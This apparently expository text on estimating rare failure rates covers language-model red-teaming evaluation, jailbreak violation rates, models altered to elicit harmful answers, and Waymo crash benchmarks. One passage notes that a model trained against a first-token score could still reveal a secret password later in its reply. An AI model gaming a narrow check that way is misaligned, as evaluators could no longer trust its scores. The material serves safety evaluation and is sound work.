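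The sum covers the deployment scores beyond the range of the test set, and the weights give each tenfold increase in deployment size equal importance. Training could reduce this loss by making the model more dangerous, for example by raising its test scores until they match a high deployment score. In one experiment without a safeguard, the squared error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest chance of a harmful output rose from about 11% to over 50%. The main version of the method therefore uses only the parts of each adjustment that would lower a score.

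The main language-model experiment used a game in which the model had to keep a password secret. About 0.3% of the prompts came from a much more effective group of attacks. A test set of 44 prompts usually contained none of these, while a deployment set of 891 usually contained at least one. The new training method reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 on passwords the model hadn't trained on. Ordinary safety training and a correction applied to the forecast afterwards each reduced it by a factor of less than 6. In a second experiment, with a simulated agent moving around a grid with traps, the new method reduced the squared error by a factor of 14, but training the agent only to perform better reduced it by a factor of 15.

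The gains were smaller on real prompts, where Schwarzer and Niekum used a version of the method that changes the model as little as possible. The squared error fell by a factor of 3.2, so the typical error fell by less than half. Forecasts improved for 33 of the 40 sets of prompts. In their first attempts on these prompts, both the main method and ordinary safety training had damaged the model so badly that it no longer gave normal replies.

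Training against a score can also make the score less informative. The password score covered only the first token of a reply, so a model could have learned to reveal the password later in the reply. A check for this used 8,064 longer replies from each version of a larger model. The original revealed the password in 388 of them and the trained version in none. The training still needs many queries of the kind that will matter in deployment. It can't prepare a model for a risky group of queries that nobody has included, and it doesn't help an outside assessor who has to evaluate a model without changing it.

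### Sampling from a modified model

Importance sampling can also make rare answers to a fixed query easier to measure. Testers modify a copy of the model so that it gives harmful answers more often, then sample from the copy. They weight each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the copy. Testers can calculate these weights exactly, but only with access to both models' token probabilities.

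Angell and colleagues modify the internal activations of the copy, then mix in the original model's behaviour to keep the weights stable. They use the cross-entropy method to choose how much to modify the activations. On harmful requests, and on queries that might lead a model to flatter the user or invent facts, their estimates matched those from plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. For example, they could estimate probabilities of about 10⁻⁴ from 500 answers.

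The reference value for each query comes from plain sampling of 10,000 answers, which yields only one harmful answer on average at a probability of 10⁻⁴. The comparison for harmful requests also leaves out queries where plain sampling found no harmful answers, so the rarest cases that remain are those whose reference values happened to come out too high. The results are therefore much stronger evidence for probabilities near 10⁻³ than for those below 10⁻⁴.

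Angell and colleagues also used their estimates to predict the risk of other queries. The chance that at least one of n new queries has an elicitation probability above a threshold τ is

1 − Pr(e ≤ τ)ⁿ

They estimated Pr(e ≤ τ) from 30% of the reworded requests and accurately predicted the results for the other 70%. But they divided the rewordings at random, so nearly every original request had versions in both groups. The experiment shows that the method can predict the risk of new wordings of known requests, though requests on new subjects would be a harder test.

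In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) estimate the probabilities of much rarer events by adjusting the copy's weights, the numbers set during training. A separate score guides the adjustment towards the event, so the method can start without examples of it. A penalty limits how far the copy moves from the original. The team tested the method on more than 300 events with known reference probabilities, some as low as 10⁻⁹, using models with about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters.

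For events in one group with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁷, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, including the computation needed to adjust the copy. In these events, particular tokens appeared in the output, which is easier to verify than harmful behaviour. On the smaller model, with 128 answers per estimate, on average 95% of estimates for events with probabilities below 10⁻⁷ were within a factor of about 16 of the true value. This is accurate enough to distinguish one in a billion from one in a million, but not to compare two models with similar risks.

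The factor of 800 and the factor of 10 to 20 reported by Angell and colleagues aren't directly comparable, because one measures computing, the other counts answers, and the events differ in rarity. The advantage over plain sampling usually grows as events become rarer, so the larger factor doesn't mean the method behind it is better designed.

### Harmful answers that the copy rarely gives

Yang and colleagues break down the variance of the estimate for a query with elicitation probability e:

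(e²/N) [(1 − r)/r + D/r]

Here N is the number of answers, and r is the share of the copy's answers that are harmful. D measures how much the mix of harmful answers differs between the copy and the original. A copy that almost always gives harmful answers has a high r, but the estimate can still be poor if D is large.

Suppose the harmful answers to a query take two forms, equally common in the original model. Half of the copy's answers are harmful, but only one in 10,000 of those takes the second form. If testers sample 128 answers from the copy, about 64 will be harmful on average. In more than 99% of attempts, all the harmful answers sampled take the first form, and the estimate is about half the true value. The relative error calculated from such a sample is about 9%, although the true relative error is over 600%. In the remaining attempts, an answer of the second form raises the estimate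 to around 80 times the true value.

The same problem arose with the pendulum, when the learned test distribution pushed it in only one direction. It can be harder to detect in language models because a harmful answer can take a huge number of forms. Yang and colleagues' penalty makes the copy less likely to concentrate on a few forms, but it can't recover a form that the guiding score ignores.

### A forecast from partly modified models

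*Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, a 2026 forum report by Pernice and Aranguri, avoids importance weights by extrapolating from mixtures of two models, Qwen 3 4B and a variant that refuses far fewer harmful requests. A number α sets the mix of the two models' token scores, from 0 for the variant to 1 for the original. In their tests, once the rate of harmful answers was below 50%, its logarithm fell roughly in a straight line as α rose. Testers can therefore measure the rate at values of α where harmful answers are fairly common, then extend the line to α = 1 to estimate the original model's rate.

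For example, if the rate is 10% at α = 0.4 and 1% at α = 0.6, the line gives 0.01% for the original model. Small errors in the measured rates grow when the line is extended this far. If testers measured 1.5% instead of 1% at the second point, the forecast would be more than three times as high. Errors of this size would be common with 100 answers at that point, since testers would expect only one to be harmful. Using more values of α reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

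The report says that the method needs up to 30 times fewer answers than plain sampling and beats importance sampling. The test was to take requests that had produced no harmful answers in 100 and identify which would produce at least one in 100,000. The score depended only on how each method ranked the requests, so a method that overestimated every rate tenfold would score as well as one that estimated them correctly. The factor of 30 therefore doesn't show how accurately the method estimates a rate. The importance sampling in this comparison drew answers from the fully modified variant, without the mixing that Angell and colleagues use to stabilise the weights.

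Pernice and Aranguri acknowledge that the straight line is empirical and may not hold elsewhere, and that testers need a second model in which the behaviour is common. The method could also work for tests with several turns of conversation, since it needs only a pass or fail at the end.

### The share of adversarial users

Methods that start with a fixed query leave open how often users will send it. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *SCARCE*, include this explicitly for jailbreaks, which are attempts to get around a model's safeguards. They assume that a share η of users are adversarial and that ordinary users cause almost no violations, so the overall violation rate per turn of conversation is approximately

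P ≈ η × (violation rate under attack)

In their data, 5% to 25% of attacks succeeded, depending on the turn. The table shows the expected violations per million turns, calculated with the formula over the range of η they considered.

| Adversarial share | 5% of attacks succeed | 25% of attacks succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 50 | 250 |
| 1% | 500 | 2,500 |
| 10% | 5,000 | 25,000 |

The attack success rate changes the result by a factor of five, and the assumed share changes it by a factor of 100. Wang and colleagues choose η rather than estimate it from real users. If attackers send more messages than other users, their share of turns is higher than their share of users. For example, if 0.1% of users are attackers and each sends 20 times as many messages as other users, they account for about 2% of turns.

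SCARCE estimates the violation rate with subset simulation. Instead of a score designed by an expert, it uses the activations of a judge model to measure how close an answer is to a violation. High scores don't match real violations exactly, so the method corrects the estimated probability of a high score with labelled examples:

P(violation) = P(high score) × precision / recall

Precision is the share of high-scoring answers that are real violations, and recall is the share of violations that score highly. If one answer in 10,000 scores highly, precision is 80%, and recall is 40%, then the violation rate is one in 5,000.

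The method's estimates differed from the reference rates by 2.6% on average, but the reference rates were themselves uncertain by about 28%, so the results don't establish an accuracy of 2.6%. Wang and colleagues calculated the reference rates by multiplying the observed attack success rate by the same η used in the estimates, so the comparison can't reveal a wrong assumption about users. Because the judge model both supplied the score and decided what counted as a violation, any violation it failed to recognise is missing from both the estimates and the reference rates.

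The correction also depends on the kind of attack. When Wang and colleagues applied the method to a different style of jailbreak, the error was about 42% with the old correction and 2.9% after they refitted it. Developers would therefore need new labelled examples whenever attackers changed their methods.

The paper proves that, under its assumptions and with 95% confidence, the estimate is at most 20 times the true probability along the path of the simulation. The proof doesn't limit how far the estimate can fall below the true value, and an underestimate is the more dangerous error for someone deciding whether to release a model.

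Ignoring ordinary users can also make the rate too low. If their violation rate is b and the rate under attack is a, the full formula is

P = ηa + (1 − η)b

Suppose a is 5% and b is one in 100,000. If 0.1% of users are adversarial, ordinary users cause about a sixth of the violations. If only 0.01% are adversarial, ordinary users cause about two thirds, and the shorter formula gives a third of the true rate.

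## Recomputing a failure rate for different operating conditions

If the share of adversarial users rises from 0.1% to 1%, a developer can recompute a language model's violation rate without new tests, by keeping the rate for each group of users and changing the shares. This calculation is called standardisation. Epidemiologists use it to compare death rates between populations of different ages. If rᵢ is the conditional failure rate measured in class i under the old conditions, and pᵢ′ is the share of that class under the new ones, the new failure probability is

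P′ = p₁′r₁ + p₂′r₂ + … + pₙ′rₙ

This is the same as giving each old test in class i an importance weight of pᵢ′/pᵢ.

### What standardisation assumes

Suppose a firm has measured the invented car's conditional failure rates in the suburb and wants to move the car to the city centre. It can recompute the expected number of collisions without testing in the centre by replacing the suburb's class shares with the centre's. The number rises from 3.97 to 20.8 per million scenarios.

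The measured rates are uncertain, and the new shares may give most weight to the classes with the least evidence. A million suburban scenarios include only about 100 in which a person steps out, but this class accounts for about half the risk in the city centre. The recomputed failure rate would have a relative error of about 59%, compared with 22% for a million scenarios drawn from the city centre. Testers would need about 7 million suburban scenarios to match that precision.

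Standardisation also assumes that the failure rate within each class stays the same. If three in four approaches in the city centre are fast, rather than half, the collision rate for people stepping out rises from 1% to 1.4%, using the earlier rates for slow and fast approaches. This raises the total from 20.8 to 24.8 collisions per million.

The other assumption is that the old conditions included every class found in the new ones. Suppose 1% of the new scenarios involve snow, which the car never encountered in the suburb, and the car collides in one in a thousand of those snow scenarios. About a third of all collisions would happen in snow, and the recomputed figure would leave them out. Dividing scenarios into finer classes makes the first assumption safer, but leaves more classes with little or no data.

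### Human crash rates weighted by Waymo's mileage

Waymo applies standardisation to human drivers rather than to its own cars. It asks how often people would crash if they drove in the same places as its robotaxis. Chen, Scanlon and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Benchmarks*, describe the method:

1. They divide each county into cells with an average area of about 1.27 square kilometres.
2. They use police reports from 2022 to count the passenger vehicles that crashed on surface streets in each cell.
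3. They estimate how far people drove in each cell by multiplying the length of each road by its average daily traffic. If a road crosses several cells, they divide its mileage in proportion to the length in each.
4. They divide crashes by miles to get a human crash rate for each cell.
5. They average these rates, weighting each cell by the miles that Waymo's cars drove there without a human driver.

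If λₛ is the human crash rate in cell s and mₛ is Waymo's mileage there, the benchmark is

(m₁λ₁ + m₂λ₂ + …) / (m₁ + m₂ + …)

For example, suppose human drivers have 10 crashes per million miles downtown and 5 elsewhere. If they drive 20% of their miles downtown, their overall rate is 6. If Waymo drives 60% of its miles downtown, the human benchmark becomes 8, because it uses Waymo's mix of miles but not Waymo's own crashes.

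The study used 21.9 million Waymo miles up to June 2024. In San Francisco, the adjustment raised the human benchmark for police-reported crashes from 5.86 to 8.08 per million miles. The table shows the adjusted benchmark divided by the unadjusted one for each outcome.

| Outcome | San Francisco | Maricopa (Phoenix) | Los Angeles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police-reported crash | 1.38 | 1.14 | 1.21 |
| Any injury | 1.38 | 1.19 | 1.34 |
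| Airbag deployment | 1.32 | 1.12 | 1.24 |
| Serious injury or death | 1.47 | 1.20 | 0.99 |
| Death | 1.10 | 1.16 | 0.93 |

The adjusted benchmarks were therefore 10% to 47% higher in San Francisco, 12% to 20% higher in Maricopa, and between 7% lower and 34% higher in Los Angeles. For deaths, the 90% interval in each county includes zero change.

The adjustment can also make Waymo compare less favourably with human drivers. Its first 100,000 miles in San Francisco were mostly in the Sunset, a neighbourhood with relatively few crashes, so the method lowered the human benchmark. The benchmark rose above the unadjusted rate as the service expanded into the busier northeast.

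A cell can still contain both a busy main road and quiet side streets. If Waymo and human drivers use these in different proportions, the cell's rate doesn't fit Waymo's driving. Smaller cells would help, but the traffic data have no road-by-road figures for many local streets, and police reports don't always give a crash's exact location.

### Adding the time of day

Chen and colleagues also adjusted for time of day in San Francisco, using traffic and crash data from 2016. In the table, a relative crash rate of 1 is the human average for police-reported crashes.

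| Time | Waymo's miles | Human miles | Relative human crash rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 am to 6 am | 5.6% | 2.8% | 1.31 |
| 6 am to 9 am | 9.0% | 14.9% | 0.66 |
| 9 am to 3:30 pm | 15.7% | 37.9% | 0.96 |
| 3:30 pm to 6:30 pm | 29.2% | 20.4% | 0.99 |
| 6:30 pm to 3 am | 40.5% | 24.1% | 1.25 |

Weighting the crash rates by human mileage gives 1.00, as it should, and weighting them by Waymo's mileage gives 1.08. The paper reports 1.07, and the difference is probably due to rounding. Across all outcomes, the adjustment ranged from a 2% decrease for deaths to a 16% increase for airbag deployments. The study adjusted for place and time separately, so it can't account for streets that are dangerous only at night.

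The last window is also very broad, since it combines the early evening with the hours after midnight. In *Do time of day and day of week matter*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues used more detailed traffic data from the company Inrix for four counties. They found that human crash rates between midnight and 4 am were 2.00 to 4.82 times the overall average on weekdays and 2.67 to 6.23 times at weekends.

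According to Waymo's *Not All Miles are Equal*, these hours account for 1.5% of human mileage and about four times that share of Waymo's mileage. If the crash rate in these hours is four times the average, this difference alone raises the benchmark by about 14%.

Scanlon and colleagues matched the benchmark to 127 million Waymo miles by location, hour and day of the week. The matched benchmark was 1.41 to 1.71 times the overall human rate, depending on the outcome. Waymo's cars had 82% fewer crashes with any injury than the matched benchmark, 86% fewer with an airbag deployment, and 90% fewer with a serious or fatal injury.

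An 82% reduction means Waymo's rate is 0.18 times the matched benchmark. Without the adjustment, it would be between 0.18 × 1.41 = 0.25 and 0.18 × 1.71 = 0.31 times the overall human rate, a reduction of 69% to 75%. *Not All Miles are Equal* reports that the 82% reduction amounts to 359 fewer injury crashes, which implies the approximate counts below.

| | Overall human benchmark | Matched benchmark |
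|---|---|---|
| Injury crashes expected from human drivers | 256 to 311 | 438 |
| Waymo's injury crashes | 79 | 79 |
| Crashes avoided | 177 to 232 | 359 |
| Reduction | 69% to 75% | 82% |

The adjustment changes the human benchmark but not Waymo's crash count. The matched figure estimates what would have happened if people had driven the same miles at the same times. The unmatched figure compares Waymo with an average mile of human driving, even though more of Waymo's driving is in dangerous places and at dangerous hours.

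Neither figure estimates how often Waymo would crash if it drove where and when people usually do. To estimate that, an analyst would have to weight Waymo's own crash rate in each cell and hour by human mileage. There are thousands of combinations of place and time but only 79 injury crashes, so most of those rates would be zero or based on a single crash.

Waymo employees wrote both studies, and the peer-reviewed journal *Traffic Injury Prevention* has accepted the second. Waymo publishes human crash data, human mileage and its own mileage for each cell, so outsiders can repeat the location adjustment. But the figures for Waymo's mileage come from the company itself, and no national rule requires it to report them.

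### An independent comparison

In *Rise of the machines*, an Insurance Institute for Highway Safety analysis, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) found that Waymo's crash rate was 68% lower than that of human drivers. They used human crash and mileage data for whole urban areas, excluding freeways, and didn't adjust for location within an area, time of day or type of vehicle.

The main difficulty for Teoh and colleagues was that people and robotaxi companies report crashes differently. During the study period, companies had to report even a scraped bumper, while IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) estimates that about half of human drivers' crashes go unreported. Teoh and colleagues therefore read the companies' descriptions and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police. They counted 22% of 736 crashes as definitely or possibly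 reportable. Of these, 64 involved Waymo cars operating without a driver.

Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles over about 50 million miles. Human drivers had 900,509 police-reported crashes in 222 billion miles, or 4.06 per million, according to Collision Repair Mag. The 68% reduction follows from these two rates, so it appears to be based on pooled totals that were not adjusted for the mix of cities. In 2024, Waymo drove four times as far in Phoenix as in Los Angeles, although Los Angeles is much larger.

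The reduction was 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and 35% in San Francisco, while Austin had a 4% increase. The Austin figure means little because it comes from only 555,000 miles, a distance over which we would expect about two crashes at the pooled human rate.

The San Francisco reduction could look too small for two reasons. First, Waymo (2025) points out that Californian police data leave out many crashes that cause only property damage, which lowers the human rate. This can't explain why Los Angeles, also in California, shows a much larger reduction, unless the problem is worse in San Francisco. Second, Waymo drives mostly in the parts of the city where people crash most. Multiplying the human rate by 1.38, the figure from Chen and colleagues, would change the 35% reduction to 53%. However, they calculated that figure for the county, and the Institute used the larger urban area.

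The estimate also depends on the judgement of which crashes people would report. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) used a language model to apply a similar standard, and it classified 26.8% of crashes as reportable, compared with 21.6% for the Institute's researchers. If Waymo's count rose in the same proportion, the overall reduction would be about 61% instead of 68%.

Another check, called quasi-induced exposure, doesn't use mileage. In a rear-end crash, the vehicle in front usually does little to cause the collision, so the number of times a fleet is hit from behind is a rough measure of how much it drives. Jang found that driverless cars hit the vehicle ahead 0.12 times for each time they were hit from behind (95% interval 0.05 to 0.23), compared with a ratio of 1 for human drivers.

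The ratio would be misleading if driverless cars braked abruptly and were hit more often as a result. But Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars were hit from behind 40% less often per mile than human-driven ones, and hit the vehicle ahead 91% less often. These rates imply a ratio of 0.09/0.60 = 0.15, close to Jang's figure. The two studies aren't fully independent, because they use many of the same crash reports.

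### Differences that the benchmarks don't match

The human benchmark includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. Waymo says it includes them because it wants to measure the effect of replacing human driving as it is now, and because nobody has reliable mileage for sober, attentive drivers alone. That justifies the comparison for this purpose, but the comparison doesn't show whether a Waymo is safer than a careful driver.

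Human-driven cars are also older on average and have fewer safety features. Waymo cites an insurance study of 25 million miles, carried out with the reinsurer Swiss Re, in which its cars had 92% fewer injury claims than all human-driven vehicles and 90% fewer than recent human-driven models. Vehicle age therefore seems to explain little of the difference, although Waymo had only two injury claims.

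In *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026), the engineer Henry Liu objects that Waymo has driven mostly on urban streets with speed limits of 35 mph or less. Waymo's benchmark excludes freeways. Including them would probably lower the human crash rate and make the benchmark harder for Waymo to beat, because Waymo's study of 50 US urban areas found 2.3 times as many fatal crashes per mile on surface streets as on freeways. But excluding freeways doesn't ensure that Waymo and human drivers are compared at the same speeds on the remaining streets, because speeds differ even within a cell.

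Weather is a similar problem because Waymo suspends service in very heavy rain or fog, while the human benchmark includes crashes in those conditions. Chen and colleagues say such weather is uncommon in the cities they studied. They couldn't adjust for it because there are no figures for how far people drive in it.

Phil Koopman, an emeritus engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon University, told Zipper that Waymo's cars drive about half their miles in California empty. An empty car has no one inside to injure. In Jang's data, 52% of crashes involving driverless cars involved an empty one. Someone was injured in 13.8% of the crashes with an empty car, 43.8% of those with an occupied one, and 28.1% overall, compared with 65.6% of crashes involving human-driven vehicles. Empty cars therefore account for about 42% of the difference in injury share between driverless and human-driven vehicles.

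Standardisation gives a rough idea of how much occupancy matters. If every driverless car had been occupied and had crashed just as often, Waymo's injury-crash rate would have been 43.8/28.1 = 1.56 times as high, with the benchmark unchanged.

Waymo assumes that 32% of human injury crashes are never reported to the police, so adjusting the benchmark for them means dividing the reported rate by 0.68. The table applies both changes to the injury figure on Waymo's website, which doesn't account for time of day.

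| Comparison of injury crashes | Reduction |
|---|---|
| As published | 82% |
| Without the correction for unreported human crashes | 74% |
| With someone in every Waymo | 72% |
| With both changes | 59% |

These are illustrations rather than better estimates. Some correction for unreported crashes is reasonable, and Jang's data come from several companies up to 2024. Occupied and empty trips may also follow different routes and run at different times. Waymo replies that its injury count includes people outside its cars and that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside. Its reduction in crashes where an airbag deployed is also 82%, which is good evidence that empty seats don't explain most of its advantage.

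### From winter to summer

Standardisation needs a failure rate for every class. If testers have only a record of failure-free driving in the old conditions, they can use conservative Bayesian inference, which reports the lowest confidence compatible with their stated beliefs. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, apply it to a car that has driven in a city in winter and will drive there in summer. Their example starts with three beliefs:

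- The winter failure probability is at most 10⁻⁴, with 80% confidence.
- The summer failure probability is at most 10⁻⁴, also with 80% confidence.
- The summer failure probability is no higher than the winter one, with 90% confidence.

The aim is to show that the summer failure probability is at most 10⁻³. After 200 failure-free summer scenarios, the paper gives 84.4% confidence in this bound without winter evidence and 89.9% with 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios. It concludes that the 1,000 winter scenarios can replace about 120 summer ones.

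More winter driving gives evidence about summer only through the third belief, so its benefit levels off. Even a perfect winter record can't rule out the 10% chance that summer is more dangerous.

The published confidences seem too high for the stated beliefs. Without winter evidence, the conservative formula for a single set of conditions gives 82.7% confidence after 200 summer scenarios. With the winter evidence, the following prior satisfies all three beliefs but gives only 84.7%.

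| Prior probability | Winter failure probability | Summer failure probability |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁴ |
| 10% | 1 | 10⁻⁴ |
| 10% | 0 | Just above 10⁻³ |
| 10% | Just above 10⁻³ | Just above 10⁻³ |

On these figures, the 1,000 winter scenarios count for about as much as 160 summer ones. The practical conclusion is similar, since one summer scenario still counts for as much as at least six winter ones.

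The third belief also needs support, which the paper draws from a drop in the share of adverse scenarios, such as rain or poor visibility, from 14% of driving in winter to 9% in summer. But a smaller share of adverse scenarios doesn't guarantee fewer failures. Suppose that in the invented suburb, rainy nights fall from 1.99% of scenarios to 1% in summer, while people stepping out rise from 0.01% to 0.03% because more children play outside. The share of adverse scenarios almost halves, but expected collisions rise from 3.97 to 4.99 per million. If testers have even rough failure rates for each class, standardising them would be a better basis for the belief.

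### From one city to another

An insurer has to price a robotaxi service in a new city before the service has any record there. The model in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* uses data from four metropolitan areas where Waymo already operates, covering 648 reported crashes and an estimated 116 million miles.

Insurers traditionally combine a city's own crash rate with the average for all cities:

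estimated rate = Z × own rate + (1 − Z) × average rate

The credibility weight Z is the weight given to a city's own crash rate, with the remainder given to the average of 5.59 crashes per million miles. Z rises with the number of miles driven in the city. Phoenix had 46.6 million miles and a weight of 0.46, so its rate of 2.90 becomes an estimate of 4.37. Austin had only 7.3 million miles and a weight of 0.12, so its rate of 10.15 becomes an estimate of 6.12.

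A new city has no rate of its own, and this formula would simply give it the average. The paper instead gives more weight to similar cities. A neural network turns data on roads, population, land use and fatal human crashes into a set of 32 numbers for each small area, and the model averages these over the city. If d is the distance between two cities' averages, their similarity is

exp(−d²/(2ℓ²))

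The constant ℓ is set so that the median similarity between cities is 0.5. The table gives the predicted crashes per million miles for three cities.

| New city | Most similar existing city | Similarity | Median prediction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miami | San Francisco | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.05 to 11.3 |
| Boston | San Francisco | 0.87 | 1.18 | 0.14 to 8.3 |
| Denver | Austin | 0.76 | 0.98 | 0.20 to 3.9 |

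All three medians are far below the rates in the existing cities, which range from 2.90 to 10.15. This is probably because the predictions seem to assume an average software version. The model gives each version its own effect, and the effect of the version behind most of the crashes multiplies the rate by about six. Applying that effect would raise the medians to about 4.2, 7.2 and 6.0, within the range of the existing cities.

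The sixfold effect may not be a real difference in safety either, because it may partly reflect how many miles each software version was driven. The paper describes how mileage was estimated for each city but not for each version.

The paper tests whether similarity helps by predicting each existing city's crashes from the other three. Giving every city the same rate produced a total score of −133.2 (higher is better), far worse than the −28.2 from treating the cities as different but equally similar to one another. Three ways of measuring similarity scored between −29.6 and −30.2, so none improved the predictions.

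Four cities are too few to tell whether the learned measure predicts better than a simpler one. In the paper's simulations, about twelve cities were needed for an 80% chance of detecting its advantage, even though the simulated crash rates were set to follow the learned measure.

Local driving data soon affects the estimate more than data from other cities does. In the model, a first million miles in Miami without a crash would lower the median from 0.68 to 0.30, and three crashes would raise it to 2.13. An insurer should expect five or six crashes at the average rate of the existing cities.

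## Bounds when the scenario distribution is uncertain

Standardisation requires knowing the share of each class under the new conditions. A firm planning a service may know these shares only roughly, and it usually knows least about the rarest classes. It can still calculate how much a small error in the shares would change the estimate, and how high the failure probability could be if the shares were wrong in the worst possible way.

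### The effect of a small change in shares

Suppose a person steps out in 0.1% of suburban scenarios instead of 0.01%, and the added scenarios replace ordinary driving. The invented car's failure probability more than triples, from 4.0 × 10⁻⁶ to 1.3 × 10⁻⁵, although fewer than one scenario in a thousand has changed.

In general, moving a small share d from class j to class i changes the failure probability by (rᵢ − rⱼ)d. If the share comes from all the other classes in proportion to their size, we need their average failure rate, which is (P − pᵢrᵢ)/(1 − pᵢ). Subtracting this from rᵢ and simplifying gives a change of

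d(rᵢ − P)/(1 − pᵢ)

The formula shows which shares deserve the most care. A relative error of 10% in the share of rainy nights changes the suburban total by about 5%, and the same relative error for people stepping out changes it by 2.5%. But the share of rainy nights is much easier to measure. If engineers estimate the shares from a log of M independent scenarios and know the failure rate of each class exactly, the standard error of P is

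√[(p₁r₁² + p₂r₂² + … + pₙrₙ² − P²)/M]

For 10,000 suburban scenarios, the error is 1.0 × 10⁻⁶, a quarter of the estimate. People stepping out account for 98% of the variance, because the log contains only about one such encounter. A log of 65,000 scenarios, which a human driver could record, would reduce the error to 10% of the estimate. Measuring the failure probability directly would require 25 million scenarios.

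The same problem affects continuous quantities. In ordinary driving, the invented car collides if the car in front brakes more than 4.75 standard deviations harder than average. If the true standard deviation is 10% larger than assumed, the failure probability is 7.9 × 10⁻⁶ instead of 1.0 × 10⁻⁶, almost eight times as high. The same error would multiply a failure probability of one in a thousand by only 2.5.

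Merritt, Alexanderian and Gremaud (2021), in *Global sensitivity analysis of rare event probabilities*, argue that the probabilities of rarer events are generally more sensitive to the parameters of the assumed distribution. In one example, the event depends on the sum of five normally distributed quantities and has a probability of 3.7 × 10⁻⁵. If each mean and variance can differ from its assumed value by up to 10%, their formula gives probabilities from 4.0 × 10⁻⁶ to 2.2 × 10⁻⁴. For systems without a formula, they estimate the failure probability by subset simulation at many parameter settings, then fit a polynomial to the results. The polynomial's coefficients show how much of the variation in the probability each parameter causes.

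### Ranking inputs by their influence on failure

Reliability-oriented sensitivity indices rank a system's inputs, such as rain, speed or braking, by their influence on whether it fails. A common one is the target Sobol index:

S = Var(E[F | input]) / [P(1 − P)]

The numerator measures how much the chance of failure varies with the input, and the denominator is the total variance of F. When failures are rare, the index can be small even for an important input. For example, the class of scenario accounts for only 0.26% of the variance in whether the invented car collides in the suburb, because even when a person steps out, the car avoids a collision 99 times in 100.

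*Simultaneous estimation of complementary moment independent and reliability-oriented sensitivity measures* (Derennes, Morio and Simatos, 2019) uses a different index, the total variation distance between an input's distribution in operation and its distribution among failures. For the class of scenario, this index is 0.73 on a scale from 0 to 1. The two values describe the same input in the same system, so engineers should compare inputs only with the same index.

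Derennes and colleagues also distinguish an input's influence on whether a failure happens from its influence on the outcome once a failure has happened. In their example, a system fails if a quantity Y exceeds 3. Y equals X₁ when X₁ is at most 3, and X₁ + |X₂| when X₁ is greater than 3. For whether the system fails, X₁ has an index of 0.9987 and X₂ has an index of zero. For the value of Y among failures, the indices are 0.08 for X₁ and 0.77 for X₂. In a car, X₁ might determine whether it hits someone and X₂ how hard, so an engineer who studied only the failure probability could overlook the main cause of severe injuries.

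Sobol indices are hard to interpret when inputs are correlated, as rain and darkness often are, because the same variation counts towards both inputs. Shapley effects, which come from game theory, divide that shared variation between the inputs. Suppose rain alone explains 10% of the variance in F, darkness alone explains 30%, and the two together explain all of it. Rain adds 10 percentage points if we count it first and 70 if we count it after darkness, so its Shapley effect is the average, 40%, and that of darkness is 60%. With more inputs, the average covers every possible order, and the effects always add up to 100%.

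The number of groups of inputs doubles with each additional input, so earlier methods worked for about ten inputs at most. Monteiro, Morio and colleagues (2026), in *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation*, estimate the effects from a single set of failing scenarios, without running the system again. They use the fact that the share of variance explained by a group of inputs is

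S = [P/(1 − P)] × (A − 1)

They find A by dividing the density of the group's values among failures by the density in operation, then averaging this ratio over the failing scenarios. They use half of the failing scenarios to fit the density among failures and the other half to calculate the average. They then sample only some of the possible orders.

On a 30-input problem with known answers, 5,000 failures gave reasonable estimates for most inputs. The second problem was a ten-input model of forest fires, where failure meant that the fire spread faster than 60 centimetres per second. Three ways of fitting the density gave similar estimates, but these didn't reach the reference values. Monteiro and colleagues suggest that all three may share the same error. Their error bounds don't account for this, because they cover only random variation around the method's own average, not bias in that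 average.

Shapley effects can also assign importance to an input that has no effect of its own but is correlated with one that does. All these indices are calculated as if the assumed distribution were correct. They help engineers decide what to measure more carefully by showing which inputs matter under that distribution, but they don't show how wrong the estimated failure probability could be.

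### The worst case over a set of distributions

A distributionally robust bound replaces the single assumed distribution p with a set of distributions near it and reports the highest failure probability in the set. Let p′ be a distribution in the set and P′ the failure probability under it. Three common ways to limit the distance between p′ and p are:

- **Probability ratio.** No scenario may become more than c times as likely, so p′(x)/p(x) ≤ c. The bound is P′ ≤ cP.
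- **Chi-square divergence.** The average of (p′(x)/p(x) − 1)² under p may be at most δ. The bound is P′ ≤ P + √(δP(1 − P)).
- **Kullback–Leibler divergence.** The average of ln(p′(x)/p(x)) under p′ may be at most δ. The bound is the largest P′ for which P′ ln(P′/P) + (1 − P′) ln[(1 − P′)/(1 − P)] ≤ δ.

The formulas are simple because the worst distribution multiplies the probability of every failing scenario by the same factor and reduces all the others by a common factor. Treating some failures differently from others would increase the divergence without producing more failures. With these two factors, the chi-square divergence is (P′ − P)²/[P(1 − P)], and setting this equal to the limit and solving for P′ gives the bound.

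The table applies the three limits to the invented car in the suburb, where P is 3.97 × 10⁻⁶, and to a car that is 100 times safer.

| Limit | Bound for the invented car | Increase | Bound for the safer car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability ratio of 2 | 7.9 × 10⁻⁶ | 2 times | 7.9 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Chi-square of 0.01 | 2.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 51 times | 2.0 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Kullback–Leibler of 0.01 | 1.9 × 10⁻³ | 485 times | 1.1 × 10⁻³ |

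A limit of 0.01 on either divergence allows huge changes in the probability of failure, because both divergences are averages over all scenarios and failures are a tiny part of that average. Multiplying the probability of failures by k adds only about P(k − 1)² to the chi-square divergence. With P near four in a million, k can reach 51 before this exceeds 0.01. The Kullback–Leibler divergence grows even more slowly, by about Pk(ln k − 1) for large k, so making the car 100 times safer reduces its bound by less than half.

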